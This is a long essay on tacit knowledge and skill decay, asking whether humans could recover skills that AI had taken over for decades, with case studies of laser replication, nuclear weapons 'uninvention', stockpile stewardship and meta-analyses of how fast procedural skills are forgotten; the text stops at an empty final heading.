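# The loss of tacit knowledge and human capability when AI takes over the work

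## What is tacit knowledge, and what would it mean to lose it for good?

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people have not put into words or symbols, and perhaps cannot. They pass it on mainly through shared practice, as when a junior doctor examines patients beside a senior one. By contrast, people can write down, store and copy explicit knowledge without meeting. Skilled work nearly always needs both. When a machine takes over a job, people can keep the manuals, but they stop practising the work.

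Suppose AI systems took over some kind of work, such as running a chemical plant or reading medical scans, and after thirty years people had to take it back. Someone who finished training at thirty, just before the change, would now be sixty and wouldn't have done the work for three decades. Nobody would have taught a beginner in that time, and employers would have had little reason to keep the old equipment or the teams that ran it. Libraries would still hold the textbooks, but whether people could do the work again would depend on how much of it was ever in the textbooks, what else it required, and how much time they had to relearn it.

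### Knowing more than one can tell

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. In *The Tacit Dimension*, he started from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". His stock example was a cyclist, who must in some sense know the muscular movements that keep the bicycle upright but cannot list them. The cyclist may even have an entirely wrong theory of those movements and still ride perfectly well.

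Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, explained this by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. People have focal awareness of whatever they attend to, such as the ball in cricket, and subsidiary awareness of whatever they rely on to attend to it, such as the bat. A skill draws many subsidiary details together into one performance, and it breaks down if the performer attends to the details instead, as when a batsman looks at his bat and misses the ball. So an expert may be unable to say how she does something because doing it well requires her to attend to something else.

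Polanyi thought that judgement works in the same way. He held that lists of symptoms are useless to medical students until they have learned to apply them at the bedside. A taxonomist likewise needs years of practice to classify new insects. Even how we recognise a face is hard to put into words. The British police of his day had a file of 550 facial features from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but the result served only as one clue among others.

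On this account, a teacher can give instructions and examples, but the pupil always has to work out something that the teacher could not tell him. Gulick, in *Glossary of Polanyi's Terminology*, quotes Polanyi's remark that apprentices pick up rules "not explicitly known to the master himself". Written knowledge depends on the reader in the same way, because it is of no use until someone understands it. A society that lost the practice of a craft would therefore find its manuals less useful, since they are written for readers who already know a good deal.

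Polanyi's account leaves unclear whether tacit knowledge can be written down. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes a definition by Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, on which tacit knowledge "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". The difference matters to anyone planning a recovery. Somebody could still record knowledge that merely hasn't been written down, provided they start while the experts are alive, but a documentation programme will fail, however well funded, if the knowledge can't be put into words.

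### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, divided tacit knowledge into three parts, which he called relational, somatic and collective.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could put into words, a bit at a time, but haven't. For example, a cook hands over a recipe and forgets to mention that her oven runs hot. Collins writes in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* that the person who knows may be keeping a secret, or may not realise what the learner needs to hear. Such knowledge is easy to recover while someone who has it is around to answer questions. It is harder once those people are gone, because nobody thought to record what is missing, and their successors have to rediscover it by trial and error.

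Somatic tacit knowledge is in the body, like balance on a bicycle. Collins holds that science could in principle describe it in full. The philosopher Nyíri (1988), in *Tradition and Practical Knowledge*, gives the description for cycling: the rider adjusts the curvature of the bicycle's path in proportion to the imbalance divided by the square of the speed, or

curvature ∝ imbalance / speed²

Knowing the formula would not help anyone ride a bicycle. But Nyíri also could not recall any apprenticeship. He learned by trial and error, falling off until he could sometimes stay on. This suggests that people can regain a bodily skill without a living teacher if they can tell at once from the task itself whether they have got it right. Trial and error is much less suitable for surgery, where mistakes can harm patients.

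Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and individuals have it only by taking part. The rules of a language are an everyday example. Speakers learn what sounds natural or rude, and keep up as usage shifts, by living among other speakers. Collins also analysed the work of a master baker. He found that machines can do much of the baking, but judging how far a loaf may fall short and still be acceptable depends on the people who share a standard for bread. He thinks nobody can now foresee a way to make this kind of knowledge explicit, though he allows that some future genius might find one.

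Collective knowledge is the hardest kind to recover once it is lost. Nyíri argued that in "primary" traditions, knowledge cannot be separated from the way one generation hands it to the next, so it disappears when the tradition does. He also acknowledged evidence against his view. In 1988, computer programs were already carrying out important parts of medical diagnosis, even though they had no apprenticeship or community. They used rules of thumb that engineers had laboriously extracted from experts. Some expert skill that had seemed inexpressible could evidently be put into words, although the engineers still had experts to question.

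Collins insists that the three kinds usually occur together and feel alike to the learner, who in each case needs contact with someone who knows. It would therefore be a mistake to assign a whole occupation to just one kind. If AI had done a job for thirty years, people would probably have lost some of all three.

### Copying the TEA laser

Collins had come to the subject by watching physicists try to copy a laser. Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, studied the spread of the TEA (transversely excited atmospheric pressure) laser, a carbon dioxide laser that works at much higher gas pressure than its predecessors. At high pressure, an electric discharge tends to collapse into an arc instead of spreading evenly through the gas. The TEA design prevents this by sending very short pulses across the laser's axis. A Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins called Origin, had one running in early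 1968 and announced it two years later, when the work was declassified. The components cost perhaps £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version before could build another in a few days.

In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories, two in government establishments and five in university departments, that had built or were building a TEA laser. He interviewed their members at length, and later visited the five North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain. Several of the people he spoke to had tried to build the laser from written sources alone, including preprints and internal reports, and none had succeeded. The laboratories that learned to build a working laser had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with a laboratory that already had one. Collins mapped twelve transfers of information, four of which involved a person moving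 for a longer stay. A go-between was no help unless he had built a laser himself. Two respondents described attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built one, and both attempts failed.

Attempts to build a laser often failed even after a visit to a source laboratory, because the people there did not know which features mattered. The builders went back for more visits and calls. One group built what it took to be an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to work and gave up. Another was given equations for the shape of the electrodes and the impression that the tolerances must be tight, and found the electrodes impossible to machine. A second British laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success. Collins estimated the avoidable loss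 at perhaps six months and £2,000.

In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021) he singled out a detail that readers of the articles had missed. Someone working from a circuit diagram naturally stood the big, heavy capacitor on the bench. The lead from the capacitor to the top electrode was then too long, and its inductance (its opposition to rapid changes of current) was too high for the laser to work. Anyone who had been to a working laboratory would build a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

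Physicists learned from the published papers that the device was possible and who had made it. Why the papers didn't help more is less clear than later retellings suggest. Collins described the journal information as very good in the 2021 interview, but in 1974 he reported that the early articles were priority claims and little else, and a member of Origin told him that an article never contains enough to let anyone else do the work. Secrecy therefore explains part of the failure. Collins has since classed much of the laser builders' know-how as relational. He also never ruled out that a laboratory could reinvent the laser on its own, and two European groups had been no more than six months behind Origin with the more advanced version. He chose to study a new experimental field partly because it suited his thesis.

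The study suggests that skilled people do not know which parts of their skill need writing down. It is much weaker evidence that skills cannot be written down, which would be a less serious problem for anyone hoping to restore a craft from its archive. A later article on the laser gave scale drawings, photographs and even manufacturers' part numbers, but the first thing one American laboratory did with the article was telephone its authors to check the tolerances.

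Repeating a procedure brings some of the hidden knowledge to light. Brenninkmeijer, Derksen and colleagues (2026), in *Replication after Collins*, observed psychologists repeating published experiments, and report that doing so forces researchers to reflect on the part that tacit knowledge plays. Repeating a procedure can also take many years. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, describes a measurement of the quality factor of sapphire that Russian scientists made some twenty years before anyone in the West managed to repeat it, in 1999. He blames missing tacit knowledge for at least some of the delay, even though the people who knew how to make the measurement were still alive, as they were in the case of the laser.

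### Where a capability sits

Capability here means a group's ability to get a task done. It includes the members' skills and the organisation, tools, suppliers and training that the task needs, any of which can fail on its own.

A person can lose a skill that her organisation still has. A surgeon who spends ten years in management may no longer be fit to operate, but her hospital can still perform surgery, and her colleagues can retrain her. An organisation can also fail while its members keep their skills. If an aircraft maker closes and its engineers scatter, the factory may still be standing and each engineer still knows his own part of the work, but none of them knows how the parts fitted together or whom to ask when they did not.

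The breakdown of a training tradition is harder to notice. If employers stop taking on beginners, the existing experts keep working and output need not fall. The loss becomes visible only when they retire, perhaps decades later, and by then nobody is left to teach. In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, Ide (2026) models this kind of arrangement, in which novices acquire tacit knowledge by working beside experts in exchange for their labour. In the model, automating the novices' tasks raises output immediately but can slow later growth if it moves novices away from the best experts. The model is theoretical and doesn't estimate how large the effect is in practice, but it does show why current output is a poor guide to whether a skill is being passed on.

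A capability can be lost when physical infrastructure goes, even if the people remain. Steelworkers without a furnace still have their skill, but they can't make steel. Replacing buildings and machines takes money, but it also takes people who know how to make them, and the suppliers may have closed too. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) treats a nuclear weapons complex as a network of materials, competencies, meanings and institutions, and argues that making disarmament as irreversible as possible means unravelling the whole network.

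A failure in one place tends to spread to the others if nobody repairs it, and thirty years would be long enough for that to happen. People cannot practise without equipment, and they teach poorly if they do not practise.

### What "irreversible" can mean

People call a loss irreversible in at least three senses. In the first, no amount of money or time could undo the loss. This is hard to establish, since people worked the skill out once and could presumably do so again. The best candidates are cases of collective knowledge whose community has gone, such as a native speaker's command of a language that nobody recorded. In the second sense, which is more common, people could restore the capability but will not or cannot pay to do so. In the third, they could restore it at a price they would accept, but not by the time they need it.

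The last sense depends on rebuild time, the time needed to restore a lost capability to working order. The loss is irreversible for people's purposes whenever the rebuild time is longer than they can manage without the capability. A rebuild time of ten years would be a nuisance for a luxury craft but a catastrophe for a city's water supply.

How long it takes to rebuild a technology depends on who is rebuilding it. The simpler TEA laser took a few days for someone who had made one before. Laboratories that had to learn from another laboratory could need repeated visits and spend months on a single component, and those that had only the literature had not managed it at all when Collins wrote. The difference was mostly whom they could ask. The banister rail shows that people may also recover a capability without recovering the old craft. Those who had to take over work from AI would need only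 some way of doing the job, even a new one. This makes it even rarer for a capability to be strictly impossible to recover, but it does much less to shorten the recovery, because reinvention is slow.

These distinctions matter to the debate about AI succession, which means AI systems taking over from humans as the main holders of power or the main bearers of the future. Some writers, including the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, want humanity to put off irreversible choices on anything like that scale until after a long reflection, a period in which it settles its values. The EA Forum's *Long reflection* collects proposals for its length that run from centuries to millions of years, so even the shortest is several times longer than thirty years. Postponing a decision assumes that people will still be able to act on it when they reach it. If AI systems did the work in the meantime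 and human capability lapsed, people could finish deliberating and still have the right to take the work back, but be unable to do so in time. The handover might then have become irreversible without anyone choosing it.

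## Could nuclear weapons be uninvented by forgetting how to make them?

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that if design stopped and no new designers learned the craft from the old ones, the world would in an important but qualified sense have uninvented the bomb. This contradicts the usual view that people can never get rid of nuclear weapons, because the world would still know how to build more even if governments dismantled every warhead. A group of American defence scholars took that view when they compared the discovery of nuclear weapons to that of fire, writing that it "lies behind us on the trajectory of history: it cannot be undone".

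The explicit knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons is in libraries all over the world and would survive anything short of a social catastrophe, but the tacit knowledge would die with the designers. After a long enough gap ("say, two generations"), even a country that still had all the documents would have to reinvent much of the craft, and MacKenzie and Spinardi saw no reason in principle why that should be easier than the first time. They compared the problem to the shaping of flint tools. Some archaeologists believe they have recovered this long-extinct skill, but it is hard to know whether they work flint as their ancestors did or have invented a new skill. The figure of two generations is an illustration, and nobody has measured how long the gap would need to be.

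### Countries that tried to copy the bomb

The physicists who started the American wartime programme expected designing the bomb to be the easy part. The newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* reports that Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because the work there would be too simple. Los Alamos ended up needing several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

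That could just mean that doing something for the first time is hard. The later programmes are a better test, because some of them started with the answer in hand. MacKenzie reprinted the 1995 article in *Knowing Machines* (1996), which sets out the chronology:

| Country | Work began | First explosion | Contact with people who had designed a bomb | Tried to copy an earlier bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
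| United States | 1942 | 1945 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | No | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | No | No evidence of it |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | No | No evidence of it |

The Soviet team had a detailed description of the American bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who was spying for Moscow. Stalin gave the work top priority, and the team copied the American design because it judged this safer than using its own. Building the bomb still took four years, slightly longer than the original had taken. Officials questioned why Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, needed as many as the seventy people he asked for, but he ended up needing many times that number. He later said that his scientists and engineers had to do all the same calculations and experiments as the Americans.

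More than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos before Britain built its own bomb. Although they had to leave their papers behind, some of them compiled a working manual from memory, hoping to avoid repeating the work. But they had not been involved in everything, and knowing what the finished bomb looked like was not enough to make one. In 1944 planners had imagined an atomic research establishment with fewer than 400 staff. By 1952 the programme had more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers, and over 1,000 of them worked on the weapon itself. The team also changed the design twice, so the British bomb was not a copy of the American one. Pakistan may have had a similar experience. American officials said that China had given it a complete, tested design, and that its engineers still needed several years to make it work.

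Livermore, a second American weapons laboratory that opened in California in 1952, had full access to the records of Los Alamos but was on bad terms with the people there. Its first three tests were failures or disappointments. MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that this was partly because Livermore had decided not to copy its rival. They also point out that, as far as they could tell in the mid-1990s, every other country's first test had succeeded. This counts against their argument, because one would expect more failures if the craft were as local and as hard to pass on as building a TEA laser seemed to be.

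The dates are hard to interpret because every country in the table also had to produce its own fissile material (uranium or plutonium), which usually took far more money and labour than designing the weapon. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore decline to say how long it takes to design a bomb. But the dates do limit what "uninvention" could mean. China took about nine years, starting without anyone who had designed a weapon. A determined country that had forgotten how to make the bomb would probably need years, perhaps a decade or so, to make one again.

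Even that may be too optimistic, since the table contains only programmes that succeeded. Iraq's programme began in the mid-1970s and had still not produced a weapon by 1991. It had plenty of money and bought much of its equipment and some of its software from Western companies, and its scientists had searched the published literature thoroughly. An Israeli air raid in 1981 accounts for part of the delay, but inspectors also found a shortage of skilled people, which hampered both the production of material and the design of the weapon.

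### Judgement that designers could not write down

MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of the American weapons laboratories, including designers and the computing specialists who supported them, to find out what this missing skill was. They discussed only unclassified matters, so the interviews focused on how designers worked.

By then the designers had computer programs, which they called codes, of up to a million lines, but they said that even these did not contain most of what there was to know. The codes left out some of the physics and approximated the rest, and a prediction counted as "pretty good" if the explosive energy came within 25 per cent of it. Designers needed judgement to know which parts of a code to trust, and they found this judgement hard to put into words. One had tried and failed to put it all into a classified textbook, and he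 said the subject was "too dynamic".

A new designer with the right training in physics worked alongside senior people for about five years before becoming useful, and perhaps ten before fully learning the job. Older colleagues reviewed each proposal before it went further, so the judgement was partly collective. Interviewees estimated that the whole United States had only about fifty to seventy good designers in the late 1980s.

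The factories depended on judgement too. According to one insider, the documentation had "never been sufficiently exact to ensure replication", and people in the plants learned to fill in what was missing. If a part was scratched, the plant asked the laboratory whether it mattered, since throwing out every scratched part would have cost too much. In the late 1980s Livermore was handling 150 to 200 such requests a month for each weapon system.

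Designers checked their judgement against explosive tests. A test left little room to argue about whether a weapon had worked, though a success did not prove that the designer understood why. The laboratories had already gone without tests once, during a three-year voluntary moratorium that began in 1958. Some senior staff left, and those who remained relied more on their calculations. One interviewee remembered people starting to believe that the codes were "absolutely true" and losing touch with reality. Then an underground test showed that they had severely underestimated how ageing affected the weapons.

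This is a worrying way to lose a skill, because the people losing it became more confident and would have seen no sign in their daily work that anything was wrong. In 1993, Los Alamos brought together 22 leading current and former staff to discuss its future, and several feared the same thing would happen again. One said there would be no shortage of people willing to certify untested weapons, especially weapons they had designed themselves.

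The designers had a motive for stressing tacit knowledge. Many of them opposed a ban on testing, and their craft's dependence on tests was a good argument against a ban. MacKenzie and Spinardi took this motive seriously, but they noted that the minority at the laboratories who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge. Neither did the computing specialists, who might have been expected to defend the computer codes.

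### How much the argument claims

MacKenzie and Spinardi claim less than the word "uninvention" suggests. They concede that anyone starting again would have the great advantage of knowing that the weapons are possible. A new programme could also concentrate on one approach, whereas the wartime Americans pursued several in parallel because they could not tell which would work. Some of the necessary skill would survive in civil nuclear power and conventional arms manufacture. The people they interviewed had spent their careers on highly refined weapons, and a cruder one might need much less judgement. MacKenzie and Spinardi could not rule out a short cut by someone who wanted only a crude device and could buy the fissile material.

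There is also evidence that the difficulty does not always grow with the technology's sophistication. Four countries are known to have followed the United States from atomic bombs to the much more powerful hydrogen bomb, and three of them made the step faster than it had. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest that tacit knowledge may matter more for a country's first weapon than for later ones.

They conclude mainly that the need for tacit knowledge would cause delay, and they compare it to friction. In a disarmed world with good intelligence agencies and open borders, a country trying to relearn how to make nuclear weapons might take long enough for others to notice and respond. That delay would be useful, but it would fall far short of making the bomb impossible to build.

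### Three physicists and a library

An earlier experiment at Livermore seems to contradict even this modest claim. In the spring of 1964 the laboratory asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a "credible" nuclear weapon from published sources alone. A third, Robert Selden, joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The project became known as the Nth Country Experiment, after the worry that some unknown number of further countries would get the bomb. According to the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified records, the physicists had to avoid all classified information but could use the laboratory's computers. They could communicate with the committee that oversaw them only in writing, because its members feared that a raised eyebrow might give something away.

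The laboratory had planned for one year, but the work took nearly three years and about three person-years of effort. It produced a design that was apparently detailed enough for a machine shop to build from. The physicists had chosen the harder of the two known bomb types because they found it more interesting. Two reviewers remarked that the government of a real Nth country might have preferred quick results. After the final briefing, James Frank, an experienced weapons designer who edited the project's report, told the physicists that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the order of Hiroshima.

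It is uncertain how well the design would have worked. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, pointed out that censors had removed nearly everything that would settle this. In the remaining text, the reviewers wrote that confidence in the expected yield seemed unwarranted. He found no sign in the summary report that anyone but the physicists expected the weapon to perform as planned. The records the National Security Archive has since published are somewhat more favourable. Frank told his audiences that the experiment had been a success, and a State Department official called the design workable. A weapon built to the design would probably have exploded, although the physicists may have been wrong about how powerfully.

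The experiment described in Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) could not have shown that know-how was never the obstacle to building a bomb, because nobody built anything. Nautilus draws that conclusion, as many readers would, and argues that access to fissile material is what holds a country back. But the physicists assumed a country that already had laboratories, explosives plants, workshops and several hundred employees, and the Soviet and British teams had most of their trouble with the work done there. MacKenzie and Spinardi had themselves noted that students could draft roughly feasible designs, so a fourth design on paper should not have surprised them.

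The physicists also had advantages that a country that had forgotten how to make nuclear weapons would lack. They came from the top quarter of American physics PhDs, and Frank doubted that just any three physicists would have done as well. They worked in a flourishing discipline, with teachers and colleagues to learn from. According to Nautilus, when they wanted to know how a test would turn out, they described it in writing, and anonymous bomb designers calculated the result and sent it back. These were the kind of experts whose absence the experiment was meant to imitate.

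The result is still encouraging for anyone who wants to recover a lost capability. A few very able people with a good library and some outside feedback can work out much of a design in a few years. Building a working version, and knowing that it works, takes a much larger organisation.

### Keeping skills without tests

The experience of the United States since 1992 offers a partial check on the argument. The country stopped explosive testing that year but kept its warheads and the laboratories that look after them. To replace the tests, the government set up the Stockpile Stewardship Program, in which scientists study ageing weapons through computer simulation and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. Ritchie recounts that the programme was also meant to preserve skills by giving designers demanding work and the laboratories a reason to recruit.

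In 2012 Benjamin Sims, of Los Alamos, and Christopher Henke described stewardship as a way of repairing the weapons complex, in work that Ritchie summarises. Part of the repair was material, as the government invested heavily in the laboratories. The laboratories also came to rely on modelling and simulation to produce knowledge. Officials needed a new account of why the laboratories mattered, and the idea of stewardship gave them one.

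Sims and Henke concluded that such knowledge erodes unless people keep maintaining and revising it. Even keeping the warheads almost unchanged took a great deal of work. Critics of the programme doubted it would replace what scientists had learned from tests.

The critics had a point, because new knowledge can replace the old only if it serves the same purpose, and stewardship has a different purpose from testing. Stewardship helps people judge weapons that their predecessors tested, but it may not prepare them to design an unfamiliar weapon or carry out an explosive test.

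There is some evidence on the second of these, because the government tried to keep the option of testing open. From 1993, presidential policy required the ability to carry out an underground test within 24 to 36 months of a decision. Staff at the Nevada test site ran exercises, and managers kept a list of retirees they could call back. Ritchie reports that these efforts did not go well. Specialists at Johns Hopkins concluded in 2021 that the country would struggle to meet the deadline, since the test teams had dispersed and most of the equipment had fallen into disuse. An Air Force officer counted fifteen specialties that would all have to work together. John Hopkins, a retired associate director of Los Alamos, said that the process would have to be "reinvented, not simply resumed". The Department of Energy was more hopeful in 2017, estimating that a simple test would take six to ten months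 with waivers and simplified procedures, but it allowed five years for a test that would develop a new capability.

All these doubts arose within thirty years of the last test, even though the government had planned for another test, run exercises and kept a list of retirees.

The number of retirees who worked on nuclear tests is dwindling. A profile by Los Alamos National Laboratory describes an astrophysicist, Guzik, who arrived as a doctoral student in 1987, learned about testing from older colleagues on visits to Nevada, and belonged to the last generation of scientists to do that work. Anyone who was thirty at the time of the last American test is now in their sixties. Mitch Ambrose of the American Institute of Physics reported in 2023 that the directors of the three weapons laboratories had added thousands of staff in recent years and were turning to retention. But hardly any of those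 recruits can have seen a test.

The laboratories have responded by learning as much as they can from past work. The 928 tests in Nevada "continue to inform the modern stockpile", according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), and underground experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion continue there. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) devoted an issue of its magazine to how it preserves and shares knowledge, including through a research library. Los Alamos is also putting some weapons education online. Until recently, almost all of it took place face to face, says Jocelyn Widmer, who leads the effort. Her pilots include the laboratory's own graduate-style course for weapons scientists. She attributes the change to the habits of new staff, who learned online at university.

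It will be hard to tell how well this works, because online lessons may pass on facts well but judgement less well, and explosive tests, which used to expose the difference, are no longer available. The question has become more pressing because, according to a Wall Street Journal story reprinted in nuclear-news' *America Leans on Fusion Breakthroughs to Turbocharge Its Nuclear Weapon Arsenal* (2026), the United States is again pursuing new warheads without returning to explosive testing. A start-up is building a fusion plant in New Mexico that would expose weapon parts to some of the stresses of a nuclear blast. The experts interviewed in Losey's *Experts* (2025) oppose a return to full testing, partly because other countries would follow and could then catch up on nuclear knowledge, so they evidently think tests still teach things that are hard to learn any other way.

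### Taking a whole system apart

Ritchie argues that lasting disarmament means unravelling the whole network behind the weapons. He points out that a weapons complex lasts only while people keep funding it, recruiting for it and believing in it. He borrows a distinction between weak and strong decline. In weak decline, people stop making or using a technology, but the parts of the system survive, perhaps dormant, and someone can reconnect them fairly easily. In strong decline, the parts themselves are gone because the materials have been destroyed, the skilled people have died and the equipment has been banned.

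He thinks the American complex started down this path in the 1990s, though nobody had decided to disarm. After the Cold War, senior officials and officers lost interest in nuclear weapons, and ambitious people in the armed services looked for careers elsewhere. The laboratories had trouble filling senior posts. Safety and environmental problems closed the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado, which ended production of one type of warhead. Officials estimated it would take at least twelve years to re-establish the plant's work elsewhere. In 1991, one critic was already complaining of "self-imposed structural disarmament".

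Each of these problems made the others worse. With no new weapons to build, people had less use for the skills of building them, and the laboratories had fewer prospects to offer the recruits who might have kept those skills. In the repair that Sims and Henke described, Congress ordered a series of inquiries, and the government put large sums into stewardship and new facilities.

One can read the same history as evidence against Ritchie, since the decline stopped once the government decided to stop it. He would reply that the government acted while the decline was still mild and it still had experienced people. Both readings are reasonable, because no established nuclear power has let such a decline go further. Ritchie calls his own analysis speculative, and he accepts that a state determined to rearm, whatever the time and cost, could probably do so. But he doesn't think that saying the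 genie is out of the bottle settles the question. To get the weapons back, a country would have to rebuild the plants, retrain the workforce, and persuade its politicians and public to want them again.

MacKenzie compares nuclear weapons with the motor car. He imagines a world with no car factories, petrol or roads, where nobody alive has ever driven and people are satisfied with another kind of transport. Its libraries might still have books on motor mechanics, but in a sense that world would have uninvented the car.

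### When a machine goes on doing the work

If AI had done some job for thirty years, the world might look a little like MacKenzie's world without cars, with people just as satisfied with the alternative. People who wanted to do the job themselves again would probably find, as the British bomb team did, that good records and some experienced colleagues still left them with most of the practical problems to solve. It would help them to know that people had once done the job, and neighbouring trades would help too, unless AI had also taken those over.

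But American weapons scientists stopped testing because of a policy, and no machine took over the testing. Everybody knew when it had ended, so Congress could see the risk and pay to reduce it. If AI took over the reading of medical scans, hospitals would still receive readings, possibly better ones than before, and there would be no clear date on which doctors had stopped reading scans themselves. A health service would have little reason to pay for the equivalent of a stewardship programme while nothing seemed to be missing.

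In one respect, skills lost to AI would be easier to recover than the ability to build nuclear weapons. A disarmed country would have lost its factories, its suppliers and any chance to check its work against real results. If AI had kept a radiology service running, the service would still have scanners and a steady supply of cases. Trainees could compare their readings with the AI's and, later, with what happened to the patient. This would be a much better education than Khariton's team got from Fuchs's papers. But if people want the work back because they no longer trust the AI or can no longer use it, trainees would lose their most convenient source of feedback.

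For MacKenzie and Spinardi, several years of relearning would also be a benefit, because other countries could use the time to intervene, but a population that depended on the lost work would suffer during those years. A state that wanted to rebuild the bomb would need only one team to succeed, whereas a country returning its hospitals to human staff would need competent people in every hospital and enough teachers to train them.

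## How quickly do people lose skills they stop using?

A hospital that wanted to rehire its former radiologists would need to know how much they had forgotten. Psychologists have measured skill decay, the decline in a person's performance after a period without practice, since the early twentieth century. Armed forces are particularly interested in it because, as MITRE's *The Doing* (2021) points out, soldiers have to stay ready for tasks they may never perform for real. People who supervise automated systems are in a similar position because they may rarely need their manual skills.

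### The rate of decline

The broadest estimates come from Corey Tatel and Phillip Ackerman's meta-analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), which combines 1,344 results from 457 reports. It covers only skills with a physical component, such as putting a golf ball or inserting a breathing tube. In each study, people learned a task, went some time with little or no practice, and then took a test.

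Some studies counted seconds and others counted errors, so Tatel and Ackerman converted the results into standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread around the average. For each result,

d = (average score after the gap − average score at the end of training) / standard deviation

and a d of −1 means that the group's average fell by one standard deviation. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, his earlier dissertation on largely the same data, translates this into ranks. A trainee who finished at the 90th percentile of the group would fall to what had been the 61st, and one who finished in the middle would fall to the 16th.

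The table gives the article's estimates of how fast skills fade, along with the dissertation's figures for how much people gained from training and when they would have lost all of that gain.

| What the test measured | Gain from training (standard deviations) | Loss per month (standard deviations) | Half the gain lost after | All of it lost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1.49 | 0.08 | 6.5 months | about 15 months |
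| Speed | 1.89 | 0.06 | 13 months | about 27 months |
| A mixture of both | 2.47 | 0.06 | 11 months | about 30 months |

For measures of accuracy, Tatel's fitted line starts at a loss of 0.25 standard deviations and adds 0.08 each month. Half of the original gain is about 0.75 standard deviations, so people lose half of it in a little over six months. The rows are not strictly comparable, because most of the mixed measures came from medical and dental tasks, in which trainees had improved the most.

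Results vary widely around these averages. In the dissertation, the length of the gap explained only about 5 to 15 per cent of the real differences between studies, so an employer could not use it alone to predict how fast a particular skill would fade.

The estimates are also shaky beyond about a year. Nearly half of the gaps in the dissertation were shorter than a week, and only 14 of 493 were longer than a year. Tatel excluded two gaps, of five and ten years, from the calculation, so his line covers two years at most. Extended to thirty years, it would predict a fall in accuracy of about 29 standard deviations, which is absurd because it would leave people far worse than they were before any training. The decline must level off eventually, but we can't tell when from these studies.

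### What the older review found

For many years the standard reference was a 1998 meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues, which drew on 53 articles. Tatel summarises its results. People lost almost no skill within a day of training, but well over one standard deviation after more than a year. Accuracy declined by 1.02 standard deviations on average and speed by 0.33. Performance on cognitive tasks, such as problem-solving, declined by 1.15 and on physical tasks by 0.75.

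The newer estimates are better supported, mainly because they draw on many more studies, and more of those studies lasted for months. Half of the results in the 1998 review came from gaps of a week or less, and only 2 per cent from gaps of more than a year. Arthur and colleagues also sorted the gaps into bands of unequal length, which made a monthly rate hard to calculate, whereas Tatel and Ackerman treated time as continuous. Some of the older studies had asked people to memorise nonsense syllables, a task with little relevance to most jobs. When Tatel applied the 1998 method to studies of physical skills from the same period, accuracy had fallen by only 0.13 standard deviations after a week or less. The original review had reported a loss of 1.01 for all skills over the same interval.

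The gap between how quickly accuracy and speed decline also looks smaller than it did. Tatel found that accuracy fell slightly faster than speed, but the difference in monthly rates was not statistically reliable.

However, Tatel and Ackerman did not study purely mental skills, so their figures cannot replace the 1998 finding that cognitive skills fade more than physical ones. A smaller 2013 review by Wang and colleagues suggested the same. Neither review compared how quickly the two kinds of skill faded, only the average losses, so the finding is somewhat uncertain. It is important here because much of the work that AI might take over is mental.

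### What slows it down

People can slow skill decay by overlearning, which means continuing to practise a task after they can do it properly. The extra practice may hardly improve performance at the time. A 1992 meta-analysis by Driskell and colleagues found that overlearning improved later retention by 0.63 standard deviations, but Arthur and colleagues found little sign of a benefit. However, 87 per cent of the studies they reviewed did not report enough to show how much overlearning had taken place, which made a benefit hard to detect.

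Tatel suspects that the benefit comes from reaching the stage at which a skill becomes automatic. In a well-known account by the psychologists Fitts and Posner, learners first work out the rules of a task, then apply them with fewer and fewer errors, and eventually perform the task with little conscious effort. Most people never reach this last stage during training.

Occasional practice also seems to help. In Tatel's data, people who had a few chances to perform the task during the gap lost less accuracy each month. The difference was about 0.06 standard deviations, a large part of the average monthly decline of 0.08. Even an earlier test of the skill counted as a chance to perform it. There was no clear benefit for speed, perhaps because too few studies had measured it.

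Accuracy also fell about 0.11 standard deviations a month faster on artificial laboratory tasks than on real ones, which suggests that the overall average somewhat overstates how quickly people lose skills in real jobs. Performance tended to decline less on complex tasks than on simple ones. But the real tasks were usually more complex, so Tatel could not tell whether realism or complexity explained the slower decline.

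It is uncertain how far these findings apply to people with decades of experience, because most of the studies followed people who had only recently learned the task. In 6.5 months they lost half of what they had gained in training. A surgeon with twenty years' practice has learned far more than one course could teach her, and there is no reason to think she would lose half of it that quickly. The figures better fit someone newly trained, such as a young doctor who learns to insert breathing tubes and then sees only a couple of patients who need one. In one study that Tatel cites, only 5 per cent of medical students could pass a test of first aid and basic life support two years after first being certified.

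### Relearning is faster than learning

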